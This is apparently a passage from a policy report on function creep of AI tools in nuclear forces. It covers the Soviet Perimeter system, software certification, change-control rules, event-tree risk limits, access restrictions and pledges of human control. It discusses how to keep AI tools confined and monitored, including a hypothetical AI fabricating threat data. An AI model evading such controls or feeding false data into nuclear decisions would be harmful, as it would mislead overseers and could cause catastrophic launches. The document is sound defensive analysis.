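All three systems are famous partly because they expanded, so they cannot show how often military tools stay within their limits. They do suggest that what triggers a review determines which expansions it catches. A rule requiring review of every new piece of equipment would have caught the Predator's laser and missiles but missed the planners' use of the hamlet scores, which required only a copy of the printout.

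## Perimeter and the limits on automatic launch

On the public record, the Soviet Union came closest to letting machines launch nuclear weapons. Its Perimeter system, often called the Dead Hand, could send launch orders to missiles across the country after an attack had killed the leadership. Most of the evidence suggests that people in a bunker still had to start it, and that Soviet leaders rejected a fully automatic version.

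### Why the Soviet Union built command rockets

Perimeter began as a backup for communications. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that in the late 1960s a government commission recommended that the Soviet Union plan to survive an attack and then retaliate. That plan required the surviving missiles to receive a launch order. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995), a thesis based on interviews with former Soviet officials, reports that Aleksei Kalashnikov, who chaired the Strategic Rocket Forces' science committee, calculated that the Soviet Union could launch only 2% of its missiles after a full-scale attack. The rocket forces' own institute estimated 10%. Only one military cable linked Moscow with the Far East.

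The solution was a command rocket, which climbs into near space and uses a radio transmitter to broadcast launch orders to the missiles below. It can replace cables and headquarters that have been destroyed. Engineers put these rockets in silos that could withstand more than twice the blast pressure that ordinary silos could. The United States had similar rockets.

### How Perimeter worked

Podvig's account and Hines's interviews suggest the following sequence:

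1. The leaders issue a preliminary command, without which the forces are physically unable to carry out a launch order.
2. This command gives a reserve command post conditional authority to order a launch.
3. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as light, ground shock, radiation and air pressure.
4. The post establishes that it has lost contact with both the political leaders and the General Staff's central command post.
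5. If all the conditions hold, the duty crew launches the command rockets.
6. The rockets transmit launch orders, and the surviving missiles fire.

On 13 November 1984 the Soviet military tested much of this chain. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes how a simulated war room in Leningrad activated a radio station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to a command rocket. The rocket relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test range in Kamchatka. US intelligence tracked the two launches, 40 minutes apart, and at first saw nothing unusual in them. Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985, according to West Hawaii Today (2012).

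Requiring both explosions and a loss of communications made a false alarm less likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that the sensors wrongly report an explosion on one day in 10,000 and communications fail on one day in 1,000. If the faults are independent, they will coincide on one day in 10 million. But a severe earthquake could both shake the sensors and cut the cables. When Hines asked about earthquakes, Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had run the rocket forces' control systems, answered that the system was off and leaders would activate it only in a crisis.

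That safeguard would be weakest when a false warning was most likely to frighten leaders. Podvig points out that the threshold for a preliminary command was not prohibitively high, because the command did not order a launch. Leaders who received an ambiguous alarm could issue it and wait. Being able to wait gave them a reason not to fire in haste, but issuing the command removed one of the barriers between a fault and a launch.

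### The crew and the automatic version

Accounts differ on how much the duty crew could decide. In *The Dead Hand*, quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, the journalist David Hoffman wrote that officers in a deep concrete globe "could launch the command rockets" once the conditions were met. Blair described a small team that carried out mechanical procedures while the rest of the apparatus was "totally automated". Podvig says the crew's degree of autonomy is unknown.

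Whether the Soviet Union also installed a trigger that needed no crew is a separate question, on which Hines's witnesses contradicted one another.

| Witness | Position | Account of the automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin | Former senior officer of the rocket forces | In place in 1992, but switched off until a crisis |
| Vitalii Kataev | Former official in the Central Committee's defence department | In place, with sensors that would fire the command rockets |
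| Viktor Surikov | Former deputy head of the main missile research institute | Designed but never built, because the chief of the General Staff rejected it |
| Andrian Danilevich | Former General Staff specialist on strategy | Explored, then halted as too dangerous and unreliable |

Surikov said he had helped design the trigger, and that the chief of the General Staff had rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, who himself told Hines it existed. Korobushin made his claim while arguing that American plans to target Soviet leaders would have been futile, so he had a reason to present retaliation as certain. He had also been in charge of the control systems, however, so he was well placed to know what was installed. Hines concluded that the trigger had probably reached the design stage and possibly prototype testing, but that it was unclear whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

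A document from the time is better evidence than these memories. In *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), Podvig published part of an internal 1985 paper by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's military industry department. Belyakov complained that a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received adequate attention. Leaders would have activated the system in a crisis and notified the adversary. Belyakov would hardly have asked for such a system if the country already had one. His complaint shows that the proposal was neglected, not that it was formally refused, but Podvig later read the documents as showing that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the command system never operated in this way.

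The whole history depends on a small group of people. Valery Yarynich was a Soviet colonel whose job was to perfect Perimeter, which West Hawaii Today calls "partially automatic". Podvig cites Yarynich's 2003 book for much of the launch procedure. Blair interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system, and said that US officials corroborated key details. Hines cites Blair, so their accounts are not fully independent. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, note that the analysts who worked on the interviews recognised the distortions of time and selective memory.

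Perimeter's current function is also uncertain. Viktor Yesin, a retired Russian general, has said that it still functions and has been improved, but Warrior Maven notes that it is unclear what he meant by either word.

### People in the American system

American planners also had to prepare for an attack that killed the president, and they relied on people to respond. Blair says that US commanders had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil, which are nearly the same conditions as Perimeter's. He dates such arrangements from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s, and presumed in 1993 that they were still in effect. A commander with this authority could misjudge the situation or act without good cause, but could also doubt a report, look for another source or decide to wait.

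People also remained involved in attack assessment, where operators check the warning software's output. False warnings of Soviet attacks put US forces on alert in 1979 and 1980, according to the declassified documents used in *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). If software had turned those warnings directly into launch orders, nobody would have had time to find the errors.

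In 2019 two Americans, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, wrote that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI, because hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave less time to respond. Their argument fits the prediction in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) that states will accept riskier automation when they fear losing the ability to retaliate. The United States may have held back from automating launch partly because its warning satellites and forward radars gave its leaders more time than Soviet leaders had, and those circumstances could change.

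### Automating on purpose to make a threat credible

A government might also automate launch to frighten an opponent. Threats against a nuclear-armed state are hard to believe because carrying them out could be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel has an advantage, because only the other driver can still swerve. In theory, a leader who hands the launch decision to a machine gains a similar advantage.

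*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested this idea on British members of parliament (MPs) and the British public. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft. In later versions, he threatened to respond to their use with at least one nuclear weapon, and either kept control of the launch himself or announced that an AI system would launch automatically. Participants estimated the chance of a Russian nuclear strike if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft, and said whether they would support using them.

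The researchers ran the experiment three times. The second and third versions dropped a sentence stressing that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat that Putin controlled.

| | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was nuclear use more likely? | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
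| Were people less willing to cross the line? | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, slightly |
| Was accidental use more likely? | Yes, by 13 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference |

The MPs matter most because they are closer to actual decisions. Their support for crossing the line was about 9 percentage points lower under the automated threat, although they thought a nuclear strike was about equally likely in both cases. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less certain of their estimates when a machine was involved, or thought backing down would be easier to justify.

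This result is fragile. On the full seven-point scale, the difference was only 0.18 points, with a p-value of about 0.04. The test appears to have been one-sided, meaning it tested only for a change in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A one-sided test is defensible because Schwartz and Horowitz registered their prediction in advance, but the study needs to be repeated with more politicians.

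The scenario also made the threat more believable than it would be in practice. Participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the automatic system was on. A real government would struggle to prove this to an adversary, and might prefer to bluff. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so the system could hardly strengthen a threat, though it could still ensure retaliation. Belyakov's proposal to notify the adversary was much closer to the steering-wheel strategy.

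The experiments therefore identify a possible motive for deliberately automating launch, though Schwartz and Horowitz warn against acting on it. A leader who automated launch for this reason would be making a new decision about the machine's role and announcing it, which is the opposite of function creep. Rules that catch unreviewed changes to maintenance software would not prevent such a decision.

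### Is creep inevitable?

Perimeter is a useful test of the claim that military systems always expand. By the mid-1980s the Soviet Union had a working system of sensors, communications and rockets. Of the four stages of automation, machines already did the information gathering and at least part of the analysis, and Belyakov specifically proposed that they act as well. Officials strongly feared a surprise attack, yet the best evidence indicates that they did not make launch automatic.

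The Predator and Maven are well-known cases of expansion, so they are a poor guide to how often systems stop short in this way. Suppose a military adopts 100 tools for maintenance and observation, and five later influence targeting. If historians study only those five, readers will find expansion in every case, although the other 95 kept their original purpose. Historians have little reason to write about a tool that only forecast faults for thirty years. Even Perimeter is famous because people believed it could launch automatically.

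This objection shows that creep is not inevitable, but creep could still be common. Some tools that appear to have kept their limits may have expanded in secret or without anyone noticing. To estimate the rate of creep, researchers would need to start with a list of tools at the time of approval and follow all of them.

Nuclear launch also differs from the cases that expanded, first because an error could do far more harm. According to Podvig, Soviet designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Nobody would set that standard for sorting drone video. But fear of catastrophe can also favour automation. Perimeter existed because Soviet planners feared they would be unable to retaliate, and Belyakov wanted to automate it for the same reason.

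Leaders also have a personal interest in keeping control of the launch decision. An automatic trigger would have taken away the Soviet leadership's freedom to dismiss a single missile or explosion as an accident. But leaders may not always want this authority, because it is also a burden. A former defence ministry aide told Hines that neither Khrushchev nor Brezhnev wanted personal responsibility for ordering a launch. Danilevich recalled that in a 1972 exercise, Brezhnev's hand trembled as he asked for assurances that the button in front of him was not real. A frightened leader might refuse to automate launch or be relieved to let a machine do it.

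The third difference is certification, since equipment that can release a nuclear weapon has to meet safety and control requirements that ordinary military software does not. Horowitz and colleagues also doubt that cautious government bureaucracies will lead the adoption of machine learning in nuclear operations.

### The final order and the information behind it

All three protections apply most strongly to the launch order. Leaders notice when someone proposes to take the decision away from them, and certifiers know which equipment can fire a missile. Adding a new source to the force status report, or a new score to an intelligence briefing, does not visibly reduce anyone's authority. In the hypothetical missile wing, the maintenance forecasts could reach strike planners without any change to the launch equipment.

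Soviet practice supports this distinction. While Perimeter was being developed, the KGB ran a computer model that scored the balance of power for the Politburo. Soviet leaders would not let a machine make the launch decision, but they were willing to consult one about whether they were in danger. Similarly, Perimeter's crew might have been free to refuse to launch, but with their communications gone, they would have known little beyond what the sensors reported.

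However, strong controls on the final order can make up for poor information if they require physical proof of an attack. Podvig says that Soviet leaders expected to wait for nuclear explosions on their territory before ordering a launch. A false radar track or a mistaken intelligence score could have led them to issue the preliminary command, but without explosions they would not have ordered a launch. But Korobushin said that radar would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first impact, leaving leaders more than 10 minutes to decide, and that their order would reach the launch sites in 13 seconds. If he was right, Soviet leaders could have launched on sensor data alone.

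In its published 2020 doctrine, Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if it had "reliable data" that ballistic missiles were attacking Russia or its allies. A 2024 amendment extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig cautions that the wording may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain, and thinks the procedures have probably changed little. But even if no machine can give the order, a leader who launches on such data depends on the systems that produce it.

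## Engineering and review measures that hold a tool to its purpose

American rules, like Soviet practice, put the strictest controls on the equipment that can fire a weapon. The US military calls its safety, security and control requirements for nuclear weapons "nuclear surety", and Hays describes these requirements as leaving no margin for error. The Pentagon's four surety standards require measures that prevent a nuclear explosion in an accident, stop anyone from arming or launching a weapon without proper orders, prevent accidental arming or launch, and keep the weapons secure.

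### How the Air Force certifies nuclear software

The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) applies these standards to software. The manual covers any program that handles data for targeting, arming, launching, releasing, authorising or monitoring the use of a nuclear weapon, or for making one safe. It centres on critical signals, which are actions or messages that help to ready a weapon for use or make it safe. A critical signal begins when an authorised person acts, for example by entering the code that unlocks a warhead, and ends when the weapon system responds. The office in charge of the weapon has to trace each signal's whole path, list every component along it and work out how each could affect the signal.

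A component affects safety only if it can interpret the signal or alter it in a harmful way. The manual gives the example of a part that converts an encrypted signal from one digital format to another, which has no effect on safety because it cannot read the message. By the same reasoning, the routing software that General Neuman proposed could carry encrypted launch orders but could not forge them, although it could still delay them.

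The Air Force Safety Center decides how thoroughly to check each program. For the most demanding check, an organisation independent of the developer in management, funding and technical work writes its own tests and looks for sabotage and unintended functions. For a less demanding check, independent testers can reuse the developer's procedures. If an update does not change the nuclear code and the Safety Center thinks it is unlikely to affect that code, the developer's own organisation may test it.

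The independent checks are expensive because they require a second team with its own tools. They would also keep most current AI out of the launch path, because reviewers have to evaluate the source code, which should be intelligible and easy to audit. A neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights that nobody can read as they would read source code.

The Air Force last amended this version in 2022. According to Air Force Materiel Command's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025), the service was rewriting the manual in June 2025 and expected to publish the new version later that year, so some details may have changed.

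### Maintenance and planning tools under the surety rules

A fault forecaster would probably fall outside the manual's main test, since it produces a list of parts to replace and does not arm or launch anything. Two other provisions might still cover it. The first covers software that interfaces with certified software, so a forecaster connected directly to a guidance computer could need some testing, while one that reads exported logs might need none. The second covers the test systems used to check whether parts in the signal path are fit to install. If mechanics began to rely on the forecaster instead of those tests, the Safety Center could bring it under the manual.

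A note in the manual exempts aircraft mission-planning software from nuclear safety certification because the operator establishes human intent by entering the targeting data. The note refers only to aircraft, so software that plans missile strikes may face stricter rules.

The exemption makes sense for the danger the manual addresses, because the planning software cannot arm a bomb by itself if an officer has to type in the coordinates. But the officer may type whatever the software recommended, and a wrong fault forecast may have determined which aircraft was assigned the target. Under the rule, typing the coordinates counts as proof that a person made the decision, which the experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt. Certification therefore does little about software that influences why someone gives an order.

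A companion Department of the Air Force manual on equipment comes a little closer to a rule about use. Under it, certain items count as certified only if they remain in their original condition and crews use them in their intended operating environment. The Safety Center must approve changes to their software that could affect safety. However, the same passage mentions steering, braking and load-bearing capacity, so it seems to be about vehicles and handling equipment. An "operating environment" in that sense would not change when a headquarters started reading a forecaster's output.

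### Change control in civil nuclear power

Change control is the set of rules for which changes to a system need a new review before anyone makes them. US nuclear power plants follow a well-developed version, section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.59). It lets plant owners make many changes on their own but requires approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for others.

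Each owner keeps a safety analysis report that describes the plant, its procedures and the accidents it must withstand. Before changing anything the report describes, the owner has to ask whether the change would:

- more than minimally increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident, or of a malfunction of safety equipment, that the report already covers;
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result;
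- exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material;
- depart from the methods of evaluation in the report.

If any answer is yes, or if the change would alter the technical specifications in the plant's licence, the owner needs the NRC to amend the licence first. Otherwise the owner can go ahead, but must keep a written evaluation and send the NRC a summary at least every two years.

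The question about a different result works well for function creep. When planners start to rely on a repair forecast, the software is no more likely to be wrong than before, but an error now affects a strike option instead of an inspection. Under a rule like this one, that change alone would require approval.

The rule works only if the original safety report is detailed. If the report for a forecasting tool described the software but not its readers, a planner could start reading the output without changing anything the report covers. The owner also screens the changes, so a change that nobody recognises as one goes unexamined. The owner compares each change with the report as last updated, so "minimal" increases can still add up, like the ten small changes to the status record described earlier. Most of the effort lies in writing such a report and keeping it current, which would be hard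 for a missile programme that cannot yet govern its own 60 data systems centrally.

Civil nuclear regulators already recognise that maintenance AI can affect safety indirectly. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), gives the example of an AI system that reviews a plant's turbine maintenance data and recommends less maintenance. The turbines then have more unexpected shutdowns, which cause the reactor to shut down too and put needless strain on its safety systems. Existing engineering practice might not reveal this risk, because the turbine tool has no direct connection to reactor safety.

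The regulators sort AI systems on two scales, the significance of a failure and the degree of autonomy. These correspond roughly to the two directions of creep, towards a more sensitive function and towards a later stage of automation. A change-control rule could therefore require the owner to record where a tool falls on both scales at approval and to report any later change. The regulators do not propose such a rule. Their paper offers principles rather than requirements, and they do not claim that the scales can measure risk in numbers.

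### A numerical limit on launch risk

Saltini and Pan (2024) argue in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that a promise to keep humans in the loop creates a false sense of security, because people can trust a bad output or distrust a good one. They propose that nuclear states agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, such as 1 in 10 million per year, and that each state decide how to stay below it. They model this limit on a benchmark that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set by 1986, of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation.

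Engineers would estimate the risk with event trees, which trace every way a fault could lead to an accident. Saltini and Pan give the example of an AI system that invents threat data. A backup system might correct the data, or an operator might check it against the original sensors. If both fail, the false data goes into strike recommendations. The table shows a similar tree with invented figures and an added step for the leaders' decision.

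| Step | Careful operators | Trusting operators |
|---|---|---|
| AI invents threat data | Once in 10 years | Once in 10 years |
| Backup systems fail to correct it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Operators fail to notice | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| Leaders order a launch because of it | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Accidental launches | 1 in 100 million per year | 1 in 2 million per year |

With careful operators, the system's risk is a tenth of the limit. If the operators come to trust the AI and miss half of the information it fabricates, the risk rises to five times the limit, even though the software is unchanged. An event tree can therefore show that a staffing cut or a change in habits matters as much as a technical fault.

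Nobody can confirm the total risk calculated this way. A state would need about 30 million years without an accidental launch to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the risk was below 1 in 10 million per year. The multiplication also assumes that the safeguards fail independently, which they would not if the backup system and the operators used the same faulty data. Saltini and Pan admit that these methods handle human and organisational factors poorly, and they would keep several layers of safeguards, as civil regulators do. They add that even if states found the risk impossible to quantify, they would have learned from trying how little a promise of human control guarantees.

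An event tree also includes only the paths its analysts know about. A maintenance forecast would appear only if someone had noticed that planners were using it. The method is better for finding the weakest safeguard in a known system than for discovering function creep.

### Technical limits on access and output

Reviews depend on someone noticing a change. A technical limit can make a change impossible without new equipment or a new account. The request for that equipment or account gives a reviewer something to examine, as the Predator's missiles did. The table lists seven measures, some technical and some procedural.

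| Measure | What it blocks | What it costs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way data link | A maintenance tool sending commands to the missile | The sender cannot learn that data went missing | Someone carries data back on a disk |
| Read-only access | An agent altering work orders or the status record | Staff have to enter its findings themselves | Busy staff paste in its text unread |
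| Restricted outputs | A repair forecast turning into an availability decision | Users lose detail they might need | Readers treat "inspect" as "unavailable" |
| Separate models | One agent handling both strike plans and status reports | Developers build and test more models | The models share data or a supplier, and so share errors |
| Origin labels | Forecasts passing for confirmed facts | More work each time someone passes on a report | A summary leaves out the label |
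| Expiring approvals | Small changes building up without review | Repeated reviews, and the risk of losing a tool in a crisis | Reviewers copy the previous assessment |
| Drills without AI | Loss of skills and fallback procedures | Staff time and slower work | Staff rehearse for a drill they know is coming |

A one-way link uses hardware that can send data in only one direction, such as an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. Data still cannot flow backwards if the software malfunctions or an intruder controls it. But a link that only lets sensor readings out of the missile does not stop forecasts from reaching headquarters. To prevent that, the Air Force would have to leave the maintenance and planning networks unconnected, or build a gateway between them that passes only faults a mechanic has confirmed.

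A tool's outputs can be restricted in a similar way. If the forecaster can produce only entries such as "inspect the guidance unit in missile 12 by Friday", it cannot report the missile as unavailable or describe its effect on a target. A narrow model can easily follow this format, but a general-purpose model needs separate software to reject any answer outside the permitted list. Shanahan warns that enforcing prohibitions on AI agents will be far harder than directing them towards specific tasks, which is a reason to rely on permissions and filters that the agents cannot change.

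Using separate models for status reports and strike plans prevents an agent from adjusting a report to suit a plan, because the model that writes the report never sees the plan. The Air Force's surety manual recommends a similar separation inside weapon systems, where designers can keep software components from sharing memory. The civil regulators also list separation and diversity among the principles that should still apply to AI. Diversity is harder to achieve with general-purpose models, because only a few companies make the most capable ones and two products that seem different may contain the same model.

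### Labels, expiry dates and drills

An origin label shows which parts of an assessment came from AI. Shanahan's proposal to disclose the use of generative AI in assessments that inform nuclear options would be a simple version of such a label. For force status, a useful label would show whether an entry is a forecast or a confirmed fault, which tool produced it and when. In the earlier example of 400 missiles, headquarters would read that the software had flagged 27 missiles and that mechanics had not yet inspected any of them. Planners would then have a reason to keep those missiles in the plan.

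Every office that passes the information on has to keep the label. If each of five offices does so 90% of the time, the label reaches the leader in only 59% of cases (0.9⁵). Software can reliably copy a label from one database to another, but an officer giving a spoken briefing in a crisis will probably leave it out. Labels can also become so common that nobody reads them, especially if nearly every document involves AI.

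Even a label that everyone reads solves only part of the problem, because it shows a commander that software helped write an assessment but not what the software left out. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) argued in September that the most consequential risks may come from AI shaping what commanders believe to be true, rather than from giving AI direct authority over weapons.

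If a tool's approval expires after two years, its users have to justify keeping it, whereas under a permanent approval, someone who suspects function creep has to object. The renewal should begin with a log of who opened the tool's output, because asking whether the software still works as intended would not reveal whether planners are using that output. Lin's six conditions for a lower-risk use could supply the other questions. But reviewers could copy the previous assessment, as Swedish legislators did with surveillance powers. A nuclear force would also need a rule for approvals that expire during a crisis, such as a short extension with no new users.

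Drills without AI maintain skills and show whether the old procedures still work. A military can easily postpone these drills, as the Pentagon did with long tests of the F-35 without its logistics software.

Engineers could also plant false forecasts in the work queue to see whether mechanics catch them. If mechanics catch 45 of the 50 planted in a year, they are missing about 10% of the tool's errors. If they catch only five of 50 a few years later, they are missing about 90%, and the squadron has learned this before a real fault got through. The planted forecasts must never reach the live status record, or the test would repeat the mistake of the 1979 training tape.

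### Four changes to the Minuteman III agent

Suppose the Air Force buys the AI agent it asked industry about in July 2026 and approves it to answer engineers' questions about missile parts. Over the next few years, the programme proposes four changes, all of them hypothetical:

1. The contractor replaces the language model inside the agent with a newer one.
2. Headquarters staff who compile force status reports get read-only accounts.
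3. Engineers send strike planners a weekly list of doubtful missiles, which the agent has drafted.
4. The missile wings end the routine inspections that would show whether the agent's answers are right.

| Change | Rule based on software modification | Rule based on who uses the output |
|---|---|---|
| Newer language model | New review | Passes |
| Accounts for headquarters staff | Passes | New review |
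| Weekly list for planners | Passes | New review, if the rule counts people who receive output second-hand |
| End of routine inspections | Passes | Passes |

The modification rule covers only the switch to the newer model. That switch is worth covering because the new model could make mistakes that the old one did not, but the engineers would still be using it for maintenance and could still check its answers. The rule does not cover either of the changes that bring the agent's output to people who shape strike options, because creating an account or sending an email alters no code.

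The user rule covers those changes, but it is harder to enforce for the weekly list than for the accounts. The access log would show headquarters staff but not the planners, who never log in and get the list by email from engineers. Those engineers may not think of the list as the agent's output, so the approval would have to specify who may receive it, and each list would need a label with the same information.

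Neither rule covers ending the inspections. A rule modelled on 10 CFR 50.59 could, because it applies to procedures as well as equipment, but only if the original approval listed the inspections. The approval should therefore list the software version, the people who may rely on the output, what they may use it for, and the checks on its accuracy. Any change to these would go through a short screening to determine whether errors had become more likely to go unnoticed and whether an error could now have a different result.

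Under that screening, the newer model might need only a technical test, while the other three changes would need a full review. All four would probably pass under the Air Force's surety manual, as long as the agent had no connection to certified software, because none of them affects a critical signal.

### Risk frameworks and fail-safe reviews

Someone outside the missile programme would have to do the reviewing. Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a policy memo, calls for a standard way to assess AI in warhead maintenance and in nuclear command, control and communications. Five bodies would write it together, including Strategic Command, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the National Nuclear Security Administration. They could test three things:

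- how often a model invents false information, under a wide range of realistic conditions and with data like that it would meet in service;
- how much operators rely on it when they are tired, distracted or under pressure;
- how the model and its operators respond to simulated attacks on the system.

Testing tired operators would address a weakness of the automation-bias experiments, in which volunteers faced no real consequences. It would be expensive because it would require trained staff, realistic equipment and probably secret data. The results could also be falsely reassuring if the operators were more careful because they knew they were being tested.

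The framework has two gaps in how it addresses function creep. The memo describes an assessment when officials are considering whether to bring in AI, but does not propose repeating it when a tool gains new users. Its scope could also leave out the Minuteman agent, because the agent concerns missiles rather than warheads and officials may not count it as part of the command system.

The memo proposes that Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office take charge of applying the framework. The AI office has experience testing AI, but it also runs Maven, so it would be judging the risks of a technology it has been ordered to spread. The memo also recommends seats for the office and DARPA on the Nuclear Weapons Council, the joint Defense and Energy body that endorses military requirements for nuclear weapons. This would bring AI expertise into decisions about new weapons, but such a senior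 council is unlikely to hear about a change as small as a new email list in a maintenance unit.

Fail-safe reviews would look at the whole system instead of one tool. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes them as comprehensive, independent and periodic, and says they aim to make nuclear systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. It wants every nuclear state to conduct new ones that account for AI. Isabelle Williams argues that earlier safety reviews may have relied on assumptions that no longer hold, such as that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately.

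A periodic review can catch changes that nobody proposed, because it does not wait for a request. How well it works depends on where the reviewers start. Reviewers who start from a list of registered AI tools will find the Minuteman agent listed under maintenance and may move on. They will eventually reach the weekly email if they instead start from the options a leader would see and trace each input back to its source. Air Force certifiers already trace critical signals from a person's decision to the weapon, and the reviewers would apply the same method to everything that comes before the decision.

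Such a trace would take a long time, and few people are qualified to do it. Williams notes that the people who build the most advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. Reviews are also infrequent. If one took place every five years, a new use would continue for two and a half years on average before anyone examined it. Fail-safe reviews can therefore back up change control but cannot replace it.

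Governments would probably keep the results secret, so outsiders could not tell whether officials had acted on them. The Arms Control Association's editorial *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes requiring military officials in nuclear states to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits. The association is working with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network on *Firebreaks*, a project to produce a menu of specific safety measures for AI in nuclear operations.

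### Whether strict review delays useful safety tools

All these measures take time, and delay can do harm. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin sees opportunities for AI to improve both nuclear surety and predictive maintenance. Shanahan, one of the more cautious writers on the subject, expects AI to be highly valuable for weapon safety and security. In the 400-missile example, the forecaster found seven of the eight faulty missiles. If a review delayed the forecaster by a year, those faults could stay hidden unless routine inspections found them.

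This is a good reason to review maintenance tools quickly while they are used only for maintenance, but a much weaker reason to let planners use the forecasts without review, because planners would soon learn of the faults that mechanics confirmed anyway.

Reviewers can also match their effort to the risk. The Air Force's surety manual already calls for lighter tests of updates that don't change nuclear code, and it exempts some commercial software that runs facility systems. In 2022 the Air Force added rules for continuous delivery, which means releasing software in frequent small updates. The civil regulators likewise expect more flexibility where a failure would have minor consequences and people stay in control.

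Suppose, for illustration, that a missile programme makes 40 changes a year to its AI tools, and that screening a change takes two hours while a full review takes 200. Fully reviewing every change would take 8,000 hours. If the programme screened all 40 and fully reviewed only the four that brought in new users or removed a check, the total would be 880 hours. The workload in this example depends mostly on how many changes go to full review. A screener under pressure to field AI quickly could pass changes that need full review, so an independent office should recheck a random sample of those that passed.

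Slow reviews also create a safety risk, because staff who wait months for an account will find another way to get the information. F-35 users kept separate records when they did not trust the official system. Planners who could not get access to the agent might ask an engineer to email them its answers. A temporary approval would be safer. It could let a named group of planners see the forecasts for 90 days, with every entry labelled and a mechanic's inspection required before anyone changed a missile's status.

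## Laws, pledges and agreements on AI in nuclear decisions

The review measures described so far would operate inside a single military. Governments have also made public commitments about AI and nuclear weapons, but most of these concern a leader's order to strike. Function creep starts much earlier, with maintenance records and sensor data, and the commitments differ mainly in how much of this earlier work they cover.

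### Pledges of human control

The broadest pledge by nuclear states dates from July 2022, when the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. They made the promise in a working paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States repeated it in almost the same words in its Nuclear Posture Review that October and added that a human would stay "in the loop". Shanahan points out that the working paper does not mention AI, but the three governments presented the promise as long-standing policy, so it presumably applies to any technology.

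The word "informing" matters because it extends the pledge to the information a leader receives. But the pledge covers only "critical" actions, which the paper does not define. When the hypothetical missile wing first bought its fault forecaster, no official would have called the forecasts critical to a presidential decision. They might become critical years later, once planners relied on them, but the pledge contains no procedure for noticing the change. A mechanic confirming forecasts on a screen without reading them would probably also count as human involvement.

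Britain's own defence AI strategy, published in June 2022, uses narrower language. It promises that, whatever AI the country uses in its strategic systems, "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". "Political control" suggests the prime minister's authority over the weapons more than the work of the staff who prepare the prime minister's information.

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement is not binding, and it does not mention informing or executing that decision. Read literally, it would allow software to assess a warning, draw up the options, recommend one and route the order. The statement did not cancel the broader American policy, and it had China's public support, which the 2022 paper lacked.

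In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin describes an arrangement that would technically satisfy such pledges. Software processes the satellite and radar data without human involvement, then gives the national leader a high-confidence recommendation. The leader makes the decision but has only the information the software supplied. This example is a strong objection to the British and Biden–Xi wording, but a weaker one to the 2022 paper, because a process without people is hard to reconcile with human involvement in actions critical to "informing" a decision. Lin would probably reply that nobody outside government knows whether "the loop" includes the assessment of warning data. He prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control", which also lack a firm definition but at least make governments discuss what the human is supposed to do.

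The United States nearly included the broader wording in an international declaration. According to Shanahan, the State Department's first draft of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy listed human control of actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions as a best practice. The final version omits this passage and does not mention nuclear weapons or nuclear command. Shanahan does not explain the omission. States that endorse the declaration therefore make no specific commitment about nuclear weapons, and Lin notes that they can also decide for themselves what words such as "responsible" and "appropriate" mean.

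### American law

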